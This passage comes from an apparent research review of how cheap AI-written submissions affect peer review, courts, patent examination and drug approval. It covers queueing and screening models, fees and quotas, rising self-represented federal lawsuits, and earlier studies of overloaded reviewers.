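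### Sound papers that add little

The researchers in Achim's model differ only in how good they are. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) distinguishes flawed papers, which contain errors or fabricated results, from valid but marginal papers, which are technically correct but tell readers almost nothing worth knowing. It cites an experiment in which 936 autonomous AI agents produced 936 studies in twelve weeks. In blind comparisons, these studies scored higher than recent human preprints on rigor but lower on novelty and significance.

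Journals do two jobs, technical validation and endorsement, which correspond to these two failures. Technical validation establishes whether a paper meets a stated standard, such as whether its code runs and its numbers agree. Endorsement is a judgment that the work is original and important, made by people who are accountable for it to their field. AI can take over much of the validation, but even a perfect validity check would let a marginal paper through to a human reviewer.

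Bichler and Gopal model peer review as a queue. The average time in review, in months, is one divided by the difference between the number of papers reviewers can handle each month and the number that reach them. If reviewers can handle ten and nine reach them (five genuine contributions, two flawed papers and two marginal ones), the average paper takes a month. If an AI screen catches one of the flawed papers and takes over enough routine checks for reviewers to handle eleven, the average falls to ten days. But if marginal papers also double to four, it returns to a month, and one more marginal paper every two months raises it to two months. AI screening therefore shortens review only if it saves more reviewer time than the additional submissions take up.

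A tool that recognized marginal papers would help more in this situation. Its advantage over a validity screen, per percentage point of detection, depends mainly on the ratio of marginal to flawed papers, but also on which kind of author gives up more readily when detection improves. This comparison assumes the tool never removes a genuine contribution. If it does, review gets faster, but the journal may endorse a worse set of papers.

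AI screening can even do harm if reviewers give presentation too much weight. In Bichler and Gopal's model, authors divide their effort between substance and presentation, and the weight reviewers can safely give presentation shrinks as presentation gets easier. In one numerical case, a journal raises authors' substantive effort about 6% above what automated validation alone would induce. After the cost of presentation falls by 20%, the journal instead lowers substantive effort by about 2%. Better screening then makes the journal's endorsement more credible, which gives authors a stronger incentive to work on presentation. Bichler and Gopal stress that this reversal requires presentation to be far less costly than substance, and that they built the example to show it is possible.

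Their tipping result is that a journal can suddenly lose all its genuine submissions when its endorsement loses credibility. Good authors value the endorsement only if most endorsed papers are good. When reviewers mistakenly endorse some marginal papers, the endorsement loses value, and the longer queue means authors also wait longer for it. Some good authors leave, so an even larger share of endorsed papers is marginal. In their illustration, genuine submissions fall from 0.97 to 0.73 as weak submissions rise from 0.1 to 0.4, on a common scale. Genuine submissions are still at 0.29 when weak submissions reach about 0.68, but fall to zero if weak submissions rise slightly further. A slight drop in weak submissions would not then bring good authors back, since none of them wants to be the first to return.

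The numbers are illustrative, and the collapse depends on reviewers endorsing some weak papers. If reviewers reliably reject all the weak papers, the journal gets slower but keeps its credibility. The model also has only one journal. If the journal had competitors, good authors could move to them, and science as a whole would lose less.

### More submissions, worse reviews

*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) describes a feedback loop that would exist even without AI. Authors know roughly how good their papers are. As in the approval game, they submit to a top journal if the chance of acceptance exceeds the cost of submitting divided by the reward for publishing, so a lower cost brings in weaker papers. AI reduces only part of this cost, because the rest is the time an author loses by not publishing in a less selective journal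 straight away.

When reviewers are accurate, a weak paper has almost no chance of acceptance, so its author doesn't submit it. Hurried or less qualified reviewers sometimes mistake weak papers for strong ones, which makes those papers worth submitting. The additional submissions then leave reviewers even more hurried. This loop eventually settles at a heavier load than the original increase in submissions would have caused by itself, and temporary surges take longer to fade. *AI and Publication Commons* (Atasu, 2026) models a similar process that begins when AI assistance increases submissions.

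Desk rejection slows the loop. Bergstrom and Gross find that when a journal has its own reviewers, desk rejection helps readers, authors and reviewers, as long as the editor's first impression is reasonably accurate. Journals that share a pool of reviewers desk-reject too little, because each gets the full benefit of an extra review but shares the burden on reviewers with the other journals. A patent office that employs its own examiners does not have this problem. Journals also receive papers that others have rejected, so the same weak paper can take up the time of several sets of reviewers.

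If reviewers' accuracy depends strongly on their workload, even rejecting some papers at random before review can raise the average quality of published work. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models such a lottery. It removes good papers along with bad ones, but reviewers judge the remaining papers more accurately.

### A compulsory appendix

A hypothetical journal illustrates how these forces affect a demand for evidence. Each year it has 3,000 reviewer hours and receives 500 submissions, 200 sound and 300 flawed. Reviewers accept every sound paper. The share of flaws they miss falls with time spent on a paper, from 51% after two hours to 37% after three and 14% after six (the formula is e^(−h/3), where h is hours).

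Submissions then double, with the same mix of sound and flawed papers. The editor responds by requiring a methods appendix, which takes an hour to read.

| Situation | Papers reviewed | Hours left for the paper itself | Flawed papers accepted | Sound papers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 500 | 6 | 41 | 0 |
| Submissions double | 1,000 | 3 | 221 | 0 |
| Appendix reveals nothing, nobody withdraws | 1,000 | 2 | 308 | 0 |
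| Appendix reveals nothing, 112 authors of flawed papers withdraw | 888 | 2.4 | 221 | 0 |
| Appendix reveals nothing, 148 authors withdraw regardless of quality | 852 | 2.5 | 221 | 59 |
| Appendix exposes half of all flaws, nobody withdraws | 1,000 | 2 | 154 | 0 |
| No appendix, half of submissions refused by lottery | 500 | 6 | 41 | 200 |

An appendix that gives reviewers no information and deters no submissions raises false approvals from 221 to 308. It also raises a flawed paper's chance of acceptance from 37% to 51%. By Bergstrom and Gross's reasoning, this would attract more flawed papers, an effect the table doesn't include.

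The journal breaks even only if the appendix deters about a fifth of flawed submissions or exposes at least 28% of the flaws, the share that an ordinary hour of reading would have caught. When AI can write a convincing appendix in a minute, the journal has to rely on exposing flaws. If a computer can check the appendix, reviewers keep their three hours per paper, and every flaw the appendix exposes is a gain.

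The editor in this example chose what to ask for, but submitters also send material that nobody requested. Law professor Wendy Wagner's 2010 article *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* describes this problem. US agencies that write regulations have to consider the comments they receive, and a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. A company can therefore gain by sending more technical detail, which the agency then has to read. Opponents with fewer resources cannot keep up and drop out. Wagner used the term "information capture" for gaining control over a decision by supplying excessive information.

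When Wagner wrote, companies had to pay experts and lawyers to produce such detail, and this expense was the main limit on how much they sent. AI reduces that expense. In the example, each of the 1,000 appendices might take its authors a few minutes to write, but reading them all takes a third of the journal's annual hours. A page limit or a charge for reading time would make authors choose what to include. The advantage of a page limit is that poorer authors can meet it as easily as rich ones.

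### Fees, delay and quotas

Institutions can also leave more of the screening to submitters, who often know which of their submissions are weak. Fees, waiting times and quotas all do this without giving reviewers more to read.

A fee discourages submissions with a low chance of success. Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026) modeled an AI-driven surge in journal submissions and, according to Achim, concluded that well-chosen fees can prevent the resulting welfare losses. Bergstrom and Gross are more doubtful. They expect fees to select authors whose institutions can pay, and they think competition between journals stops them from charging much. If a journal raised its fee, fewer submissions would compete for its space. They conjecture that this would appeal mainly to weaker authors, while the best authors, who have little to fear from competition, would go to a cheaper journal. Courts, patent offices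 and drug regulators face much less competition than journals, so the objection about competition between journals hardly applies to them, but the concern about ability to pay does.

Delay also burdens submitters. In a 2013 model by Christopher Cotton, which Lawford (2026) discusses in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, the best screening comes from combining moderate fees with moderate delays. The combination avoids putting the whole burden on authors who are short of money or on those who are short of time. But unlike a fee, which raises revenue, a delay benefits nobody directly, and it holds up good work along with bad. It may also have little effect on someone who uses AI to send out dozens of papers and doesn't depend on any one of them. In Bichler and Gopal's model, delay drives away some genuine authors.

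Lawford's own model is about quotas. An author who has several papers but may submit only two will choose the best two. The journal does not need to judge quality, detect AI or collect money. The author only needs to rank the papers, not estimate their chances realistically. Lawford cites evidence that authors are much better at ranking their papers than at estimating their chances. At one computer science conference, the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance when the actual rate was about 25%. At another, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

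He compares quotas with fees that produce the same number of submissions. For example, suppose every author has eight candidate papers whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and reviewers can handle an average of two per author.

- With a quota of two, the average quality of the reviewed papers is 0.83.
- With a fee that all authors mind equally, they submit only papers above 0.75, and the average is 0.88. The fee does better because an author with four excellent papers can submit all four.
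- If half the authors mind the fee twice as much as the rest, the fee that produces the same load shuts them out completely. The other half submit four papers each, and the average falls to 0.75.

Fees work better than quotas when submitters are similarly able to pay, but worse when they are not. With ten candidate papers and a quota of two, the quota does at least as well as the fee if authors' sensitivity to the fee varies by about 15% of its average or more.

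A quota also makes easier production an advantage, because authors can pick their best papers from a larger pool. If AI lets each author produce twenty candidate papers instead of eight, with the same average quality, the best two average 0.93. But this only works when submitters have several candidates to choose from. Most litigants and complainants have only one, so a limit of two would not screen any of them out. Authors could also respond to a quota by making each paper broader, which would create the burden that Achim describes.

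### How fixed is the pool?

These models share the premise that review capacity does not keep up with submissions. Whether that is true depends on why submissions are rising. *Science Utopia?* (2026) reports a simulation of academic publishing in which, after ten years, reviewers do slightly more than two reviews each whether or not the number of researchers grows, because new researchers also review. AI mostly lets existing researchers write more papers, which adds work without adding reviewers. Regulators and courts face a similar problem, because extra applicants and litigants never become reviewers.

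The economist Joshua Gans doesn't expect AI to speed up authors enough to overwhelm journals. He spent a year trying to produce papers much faster with it and concluded that he could not. But he is an established researcher writing careful papers, and AI may save much more time for people who care less about quality. Achim cites estimates by Kusumegi and colleagues that researchers' output rose by 24% to 89% after they adopted language models, depending on the field and the researcher.

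Achim also assumes that AI does not make reviewing easier. If it made checking as easy as writing, reviewers could keep up with the broader papers that the editor has to demand. According to UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire*, which summarizes another model, an AI assessment can improve review even if it is less accurate than a human one, provided that it frees reviewers to look more deeply elsewhere. But reviewers may not use the time that way. Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, considers reviewers who can submit a plausible AI-written report without evaluating the paper. In this model, their effort collapses abruptly once AI passes a certain level of capability, and the reports the editor receives become much less informative.

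## Filing records: where submissions have risen and where they have not

The models in the last section assume that submissions grow faster than review capacity. Filing records show that this has happened at some institutions but not others. Submissions have jumped in US federal courts and at scientific journals, while US patent applications have hardly grown.

### Self-represented litigants in US federal courts

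For two decades, about one in nine civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners, involved a self-represented litigant. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023 (ending September 30), then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before ChatGPT to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *A Spike in Pro Se Filings Is Not Leading to Success* (2026) gives a newer count of 29,323 for 2026, as of May.

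Shah and Levy drew on 4.5 million cases and 46 million docket entries, which record each filing, order and hearing in a case. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analyzed 2.8 million filings and counted only plaintiffs without lawyers. The percentages in the two studies look similar but are shares of different totals. All the percentages exclude prisoners' cases.

| Before ChatGPT | Latest figure | Share of what | Study |
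|---|---|---|---|
| About 11% | 16.8% (fiscal 2025) | Civil cases with a self-represented litigant on either side, from the courts' annual tables | Shah and Levy |
| About 14% | 19.9% (fiscal 2025) | The same, from a database of individual cases | Shah and Levy |
| 11.3% | 16.9% (December 2022 to September 2025) | Civil cases whose plaintiff had no lawyer | Cohen-Sasson |
| 11.3% | 22.3% (July to September 2025) | The same, in a single quarter | Cohen-Sasson |
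| 0.1% | 18.0% (early 2026) | Sampled complaints, from lawyers and self-represented litigants alike, in which a detector found AI text | Shah and Levy |

The growth comes from people suing without a lawyer. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. All but six states had more self-represented cases in fiscal 2025 than in their busiest year before ChatGPT.

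Vermont had the steepest rise, from about 45 cases a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs asked a judge to order the immigration service to decide a pending application. Shah and Levy trace the rise to guides that applicants shared online. In one, a Reddit user described having Microsoft Copilot draft the petition and then paying a lawyer $150 to polish it. Each plaintiff had a real application and a specific grievance about the delay, so there is no reason to think these were bad cases. Vermont's cases add less than half a percentage point to the national share.

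Most of the new self-represented plaintiffs do not seem to have dropped a lawyer they would otherwise have hired. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, count 21% more cases with lawyers in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2022, but 3% fewer than in 2019. From 2019 to 2025, the annual number of cases with lawyers fell by only about 6,000, while the number of self-represented cases rose by about 16,000.

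### Was AI the cause?

Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so researchers can't compare people with and without it. Shah and Levy acknowledge that their study is descriptive. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes two other explanations for the rise in filings. Households fell deeper into debt after 2021, and in 2025 the federal government cut back its own enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which left more people to sue for themselves.

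The best evidence that AI has increased self-representation comes from comparing types of federal case, because the plaintiffs face the same courts and the same $405 filing fee. If AI does this by making complaints easier to write, self-representation should rise most where plaintiffs have to compose a complaint from scratch. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern. In fiscal 2025, 38% of civil rights plaintiffs had no lawyer, up from an average of 26% before ChatGPT. In intellectual property cases, where writing the complaint is a small part of the work, the share rose by only half a percentage point. In Social Security appeals it fell from 6.4% to 4.0%, probably because representatives with capped fees already handle most of these claims. Outside the federal system, filings in California's small claims courts did not rise. Lawyers are not allowed to appear there, and the plaintiff fills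 in a one-page form, so a chatbot saves little work.

Georgetown Law points out that poorer people bring more civil rights and consumer cases than patent cases, so hardship could produce a similar pattern. But because creditors usually sue debtors, hardship should also increase the number of defendants without lawyers, and that number fell. This is a weak test, since most debt suits go to state courts. Fee waivers are more informative. *The New Pro Se* reports that 35.9% of self-represented plaintiffs had the filing fee waived after ChatGPT's release, down from 42.3% before. Given the filing counts, plaintiffs without a waiver account for roughly three-quarters of the increase.

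An earlier recession also gives some idea of how much hardship can increase self-represented filings. Georgetown Law counts a 42% rise between 2008 and 2012, while Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* cites court figures showing a rise of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. Even the larger figure is about half of the 86% increase that Zhang and colleagues found between fiscal 2022 and 2025.

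The change in federal enforcement came too late to explain the start of the increase, since the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% by September 2024, four months before the new administration took office. It may explain part of the increase in fiscal 2025, when the number of cases rose by another 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that publishes AI benchmarks, also compared civilians with prisoners in 89 court districts. Prisoners use the same courts but generally have little access to chatbots. Relative to the prisoners' share, the self-represented share of civilian cases rose by 0.3 percentage points in fiscal 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. Adjusting for earlier trends lowers the 2025 figure to 5.7 points. The comparison rules out causes that affect everyone in a district equally, such as a change in how clerks record cases, but not debt or weaker federal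 enforcement, which would affect civilians more than prisoners. The prisoners' share also had little room to rise, because about nine in ten of their cases were already self-represented.

AI probably caused much of the increase, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its share. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that no one has been able to show whether AI is causing lawsuits that would not otherwise have come to court. It clearly has in some cases, such as that of Nan Zhong, a Google engineering manager. Law360 Pulse reports that he contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organizations about suing universities that had rejected his son. None took the case, so he and his son drafted the complaints with AI, and he has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits.

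### AI text in the complaints

Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026, through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 66 of the 800 since. The share flagged rose every year, from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints per year, the true figure for early 2026 could plausibly be from 13% to 24%.

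That 18% is not the share of self-represented litigants who use AI, although Georgetown Law describes the whole sample as self-represented. The complaints come from a public archive, and the people who upload documents to it are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers, so Shah and Levy think self-represented litigants are underrepresented in the sample. If they use AI more than lawyers do, the sample understates how common AI text is in federal complaints.

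Georgetown Law objects that the benchmark behind Pangram's reputation did not include legal text, that AI detectors disproportionately flag the writing of non-native English speakers, and that paraphrasing can hide AI text from them. Pangram flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which largely answers the first objection. This result is weaker evidence against the second, because lawyers probably wrote most of those complaints. Still, a constant rate of false alarms could not produce a rising trend, and any AI text the detector misses would make the true rate higher. Even a perfect detector, though, could not show whether a plaintiff would have sued without AI.

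Cohen-Sasson built a simpler measure and applied it to 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs. It flags complaints that combine sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely, the flagged share rose 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. Among those on official court forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose, it rose 4.3 points. The measure also flagged some complaints written before ChatGPT existed, so some of the recent flags must be false alarms too.

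### What the courts did with the extra cases

Shah and Levy found that each case now involves more activity, which suggests that many of the new cases are not so plainly hopeless that judges can dispose of them quickly. In the 54 of 94 districts with complete records, self-represented cases from the second quarter of 2025 generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. This increase reflects both more cases and more activity in each one. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. They also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

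Docket entries per self-represented case rose by 48% in types of case where self-representation was already common, but hardly changed in more specialized cases. Docket entries are only a rough guide to a judge's workload, since an entry may be a scheduling notice or a hundred-page motion.

Federal courts finish about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as they did in 2015–2019, even though the number they finish in that time has risen from about 2,000 a quarter to more than 4,000. The number of federal judges has grown only modestly since 1990. To keep up, judges and their staff must have worked longer, taken time from other matters, or given each case less attention. The records don't show which. If judges are giving each case less attention, the courts could be making more mistakes without any change in completion rates.

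Outcomes have changed little. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT's release and 63% after. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%. This is some evidence against a large increase in much weaker cases. But outcomes also depend on how carefully judges examine the cases, so these figures don't prove that the quality of cases has stayed the same.

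Cohen-Sasson's results are less favorable to AI-written complaints. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the complaints flagged as AI-written and 53.6% of the others. Cases with flagged complaints were more likely to end before the defendant answered, although those complaints cited more law, with 6.0 citations per thousand words against 4.4. The flagged complaints also came more often from people who had not appeared in the sample before, so they were not just the work of a few habitual litigants.

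Part of the gap in dismissals may come from timing. Because AI use has grown, flagged complaints tend to be more recent, so fewer of them have had time to finish, and those that have finished will disproportionately be cases that failed quickly. Shah and Levy avoid this problem by following every case for the same 180 days.

Law360 Pulse also reports that plaintiffs with AI-flagged complaints won 6.4% of the time (about 3 of 47 judgments), compared with 8.4% for the others (about 28 of 333). With so few wins, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

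### Journals and preprints

Submissions to the largest scientific publishers are also growing quickly. Elsevier received more than 4.2 million in 2025, according to its owner RELX's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), up from 3.5 million in 2024. On an earnings call in July 2026, RELX reported further growth of more than 20% in the first half of the year. Achim cites an increase of more than 30% at Springer Nature, to 3.1 million in 2025. At arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, submissions grew by 14.3%, from 248,823 to 284,486. For comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by roughly 4% to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

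The publishers' totals probably overstate the growth in new papers. A manuscript that several journals reject in turn counts as several submissions, and publishers also attract more manuscripts by starting new journals. Elsevier launched 75 open access journals in 2025, and Springer Nature launched 50 journals. Authors normally post a paper to arXiv only once, so arXiv's slower growth may be closer to the true increase, at least in the fields it covers.

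Elsevier's own figures are some evidence that the additional submissions are weaker than the rest. MarketBeat's *Relx Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that the number of articles Elsevier published rose by 10% in 2025. That is about 70,000 more articles from about 700,000 more submissions, or one in ten, compared with about one in five for all submissions. Some of the new manuscripts were still under review at the end of the year, and some journals may have had no room for more articles, so any difference in quality could be smaller than it appears.

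Good writing has also become a less reliable sign of quality for editors. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers' output rose after they adopted language models. In the same study, Achim reports, more sophisticated writing went with a better chance of publication when people wrote without AI, but with a worse chance when they used it. An editor who still favors polished manuscripts may therefore be sending reviewers some of the weakest ones. The output estimates could be too high if researchers tend to take up AI when they already have several papers to write.

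Authors do some of the additional checking themselves. In a survey that Achim cites, 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI said they spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. This reduces referees' work only if authors catch mistakes that referees would otherwise have to find.

Editors were finding it harder to recruit reviewers long before ChatGPT. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. More recent data from a large submission system, also cited by Achim, show that reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and only 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled, so the total number of acceptances has probably stayed about the same or risen slightly, while submissions keep growing.

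### Patents and drugs

Patent applications have not surged in the same way. In *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, USPTO Director Squires (2026) told Congress that the office received 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2% more than the year before. The backlog of unexamined applications fell from 837,928 in January 2025 to 776,995 in April 2026 (USPTO, 2026). For the first time in nearly a decade, examiners were getting through applications faster than new ones arrived.

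The average time until an examiner's first response nevertheless rose from 20.5 months in January 2025 to 22.2 months in February 2026. Squires attributes this to a decision to work through the oldest applications first. An application that has waited three years enters the average only when an examiner responds to it, so clearing old cases raises the average for a while. Neither the backlog nor the average wait shows how thoroughly examiners searched.

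Counting applications can also miss growth in their size, because an application with forty claims counts the same as an application with one. To find out whether AI has made examination harder, the office would need to track the number and length of claims as well.

Squires says that some people file large numbers of patent applications without paying the fees or intending to obtain a patent, and that processing them wastes significant patent office resources. He doesn't say how many such applications there are or whether AI wrote them.

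Drug applications have shown no surge comparable to the one at journals. The FDA's drug center counted more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, but that count covers companies that used AI somewhere in developing or testing a drug, and does not measure how many applications exist because AI made them easier to prepare. A surge would take time to appear, because an application filed in 2026 usually depends on trials planned years earlier. If AI helps companies find more promising drugs, the increase should appear first in requests to begin testing in people.

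### How much of the work AI removes

The most plausible explanation for these differences is that writing makes up a different share of the total cost in each case. If a lawyer would charge $10,000 to bring a federal lawsuit, a plaintiff who uses a chatbot instead pays only the $405 filing fee and saves 96%. A company that wants a patent might pay an attorney $10,000 and the patent office $2,000. If AI halves the attorney's bill, the company saves 42%, but it still needs an invention to patent. A drug company that saves $1 million on the paperwork for a $200 million trial reduces its costs by 0.5%.

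A fee does little to limit submissions if it is small compared with what the submitter hopes to gain. The courts' $405 fee did not prevent the increase in lawsuits, and most of the additional plaintiffs apparently paid it. Hiring a lawyer used to be a much larger obstacle than the fee.

This explanation fits journals less well, since much research requires experiments. But AI helps researchers write up results they already have, and some papers, such as those that mine public health surveys, need no new data. Submissions could therefore grow quickly even if the number of experiments did not.

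The patent office may also be more vulnerable to a rise in applications than its filing figures suggest. Most applicants still pay an attorney, which limits how much AI can save them. If inventors began using chatbots to draft and file their own applications, as self-represented litigants now do with complaints, their expenses would fall almost as steeply as the litigants' have.

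## Studies of overloaded reviewers before generative AI

Filing records show how much work reaches reviewers, but not whether reviewers make more mistakes when they have more work. Some older studies address this with natural experiments, in which reviewers' time or workload changed for a reason unrelated to the merits of the submissions. The quality of the submissions should then stay about the same, so if decisions shift, the change in time or workload is the most likely cause.

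### Patent examiners with less time

The US patent office cuts the hours an examiner may spend on an application by roughly 10% to 15% with each promotion. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through these promotions to see how their decisions changed. The study covers about 1.2 million applications and 9,000 examiners from 2001 to 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so a newly promoted examiner should not receive better applications than before.

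The table shows the hours for a complex field and a simple one, and how much more often examiners granted patents at each pay grade than they had at GS-7.

| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Change in grant rate (points) | Change after allowing for years of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
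| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

Patent examiners promoted from GS-7 to GS-14 had about half as much time for each application. Their grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The office granted 68% of applications overall.

Less time leads to more grants because US law presumes that an application deserves a patent. To refuse one, the examiner has to find a reason and explain it, while a grant needs almost no justification. Refusals for obviousness take the most work. An examiner can show that an invention is not new by citing a single earlier document that describes it, but showing that it is obvious usually means combining several documents and explaining why a skilled person would have done the same. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the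 share of obviousness among the grounds for refusal fell by about 5 percentage points, from an average of 45%. Refusals on other grounds leveled off but did not fall.

Examiners also seem to have searched less. On average, they found 55% of the earlier documents cited in the patents they granted, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share fell by 5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, or by 2 points after allowing for experience. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that this share is a crude measure of searching. It also covers only successful applications.

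To test whether the extra patents were sound, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,103 US patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices allowed the invention in 44% of cases. This share was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners.

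The extra patents were weaker than this drop in the average suggests, because most patents in the GS-14 group would have been granted anyway. If the extra grants were between a seventh and a quarter of that group, as the grant rates suggest, they were roughly 25 to 50 percentage points less likely than the others to succeed in both foreign offices. A gap that large is hard to explain if the extra patents were as good as the rest, although a foreign refusal does not prove that a US patent is invalid.

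The main objection is that promotion changes more than the time an examiner gets for each application. Supervisors also check senior examiners less, and from the upper part of GS-13 onward examiners can sign some or all of their decisions alone, so they might grant more patents because they are supervised less. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grants also rose at earlier promotions, which carried no new signing powers, and that the refusals that became rarer were the most time-consuming kind. The grant rate also jumped at each promotion and then drifted down over the following years, which would make sense if examiners were gradually learning to work within their new time limits. Lighter supervision would explain this pattern only if supervisors relaxed after each promotion and then slowly became stricter again.

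### Is careful examination worth its price?

In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Lemley (2001) argues that bad patents may not matter much, because most patents go unused or serve harmless purposes such as helping a company raise money. Very few owners license their patents or sue over them. He therefore thinks society should spend its money on examining the few patents that matter thoroughly in court, while the patent office remains "rationally ignorant" about the rest.

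Suppose better examination would cost $2,000 per application, and one application in a hundred leads to a dispute. The office would then spend $200,000 for each disputed application. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many disputes it would prevent and how much they would have cost.

Frakes and Wasserman's *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019) reached the opposite conclusion from Lemley's, estimating that giving examiners more time would save more than it cost. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, the additional time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in legal costs in court and during the application process. The estimate leaves out what customers and competitors lose when an invalid patent keeps a rival product off the market. Including those losses would strengthen the case for more time.

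Some practitioners doubt that better examination would prevent so many disputes. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) quotes one who says that no examination costing $10,000 to $20,000 could make a patent immune to challenge, because the procedures for challenging patents do not apply the legal presumption that a granted patent is valid.

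Lemley's argument works only where a mistake does little harm before somebody corrects it. It is much less persuasive for drugs, because patients start taking them as soon as the regulator approves them.

### Drugs approved near a deadline

The FDA promises to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The schedule cut the average review from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

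In a 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They found that the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the near-deadline drugs. Because withdrawals are rare, this estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

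The FDA said it could not replicate the numbers. Carpenter then published a correction, described in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He acknowledged mistakes the agency had pointed out, said the agency's own records also contained errors, and stood by his conclusion. In the revised data, 88 drugs approved near deadlines between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, so a few errors in the records could change the rate substantially. Reclassifying four of them would lower it to 10%.

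The comparison also has a weakness that better records would not fix, because drugs do not reach the deadline at random. Reviewers may approve a drug with clear benefits early and argue about an ambiguous one until the last week. The ambiguous drug might cause more trouble later however long they spent on it. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports a related objection from Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, who said that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times are unusual, and may have been safer for reasons unrelated to time pressure.

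A follow-up study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals cluster before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli responded in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis omitted obvious confounding variables and that its data contained several clear errors.

Later research on informal deadlines avoids part of this problem. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2021) discusses drugs approved at the end of a month or year, when officials seem to hurry to finish pending work even though no rule requires it. The end of December has no obvious connection to a drug's risk, although officials still choose which files to finish by then. The brief puts the implied loss at between $1.2 billion and $8 billion a year. It also argues that even if the FDA is too cautious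 in general, a common defense of quick approvals, it makes no sense to relax the standard only for drugs that happen to come up for approval at the end of the month.

The brief proposes either spreading approvals more evenly over time or using a "holding tank," in which some drugs approved in busy periods get a second review before final clearance. A holding tank could work at any institution that knows when its reviewers were under the most pressure.

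### Appeals in two crowded courts

The third natural experiment began in February 2002, when the US Attorney General promised to clear a backlog of 56,000 deportation cases. The Justice Department's immigration appeals board began deciding cases much faster, often with one member issuing an unexplained order. It upheld more deportations, and many more immigrants appealed to the federal courts of appeals, each of which covers a group of states. Most of these appeals went to the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. Their caseloads rose by more than 40%, while those of the other circuits barely changed.

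In *Lightened Scrutiny*, Huang (2011) studied whether the surge in immigration appeals affected these courts' other work. He measured how often judges reversed a trial court, at least in part, in civil cases such as contract, injury and copyright disputes. Immigration appeals go straight from the agency to the appeals courts, so the surge could not have affected civil cases by crowding the trial courts.

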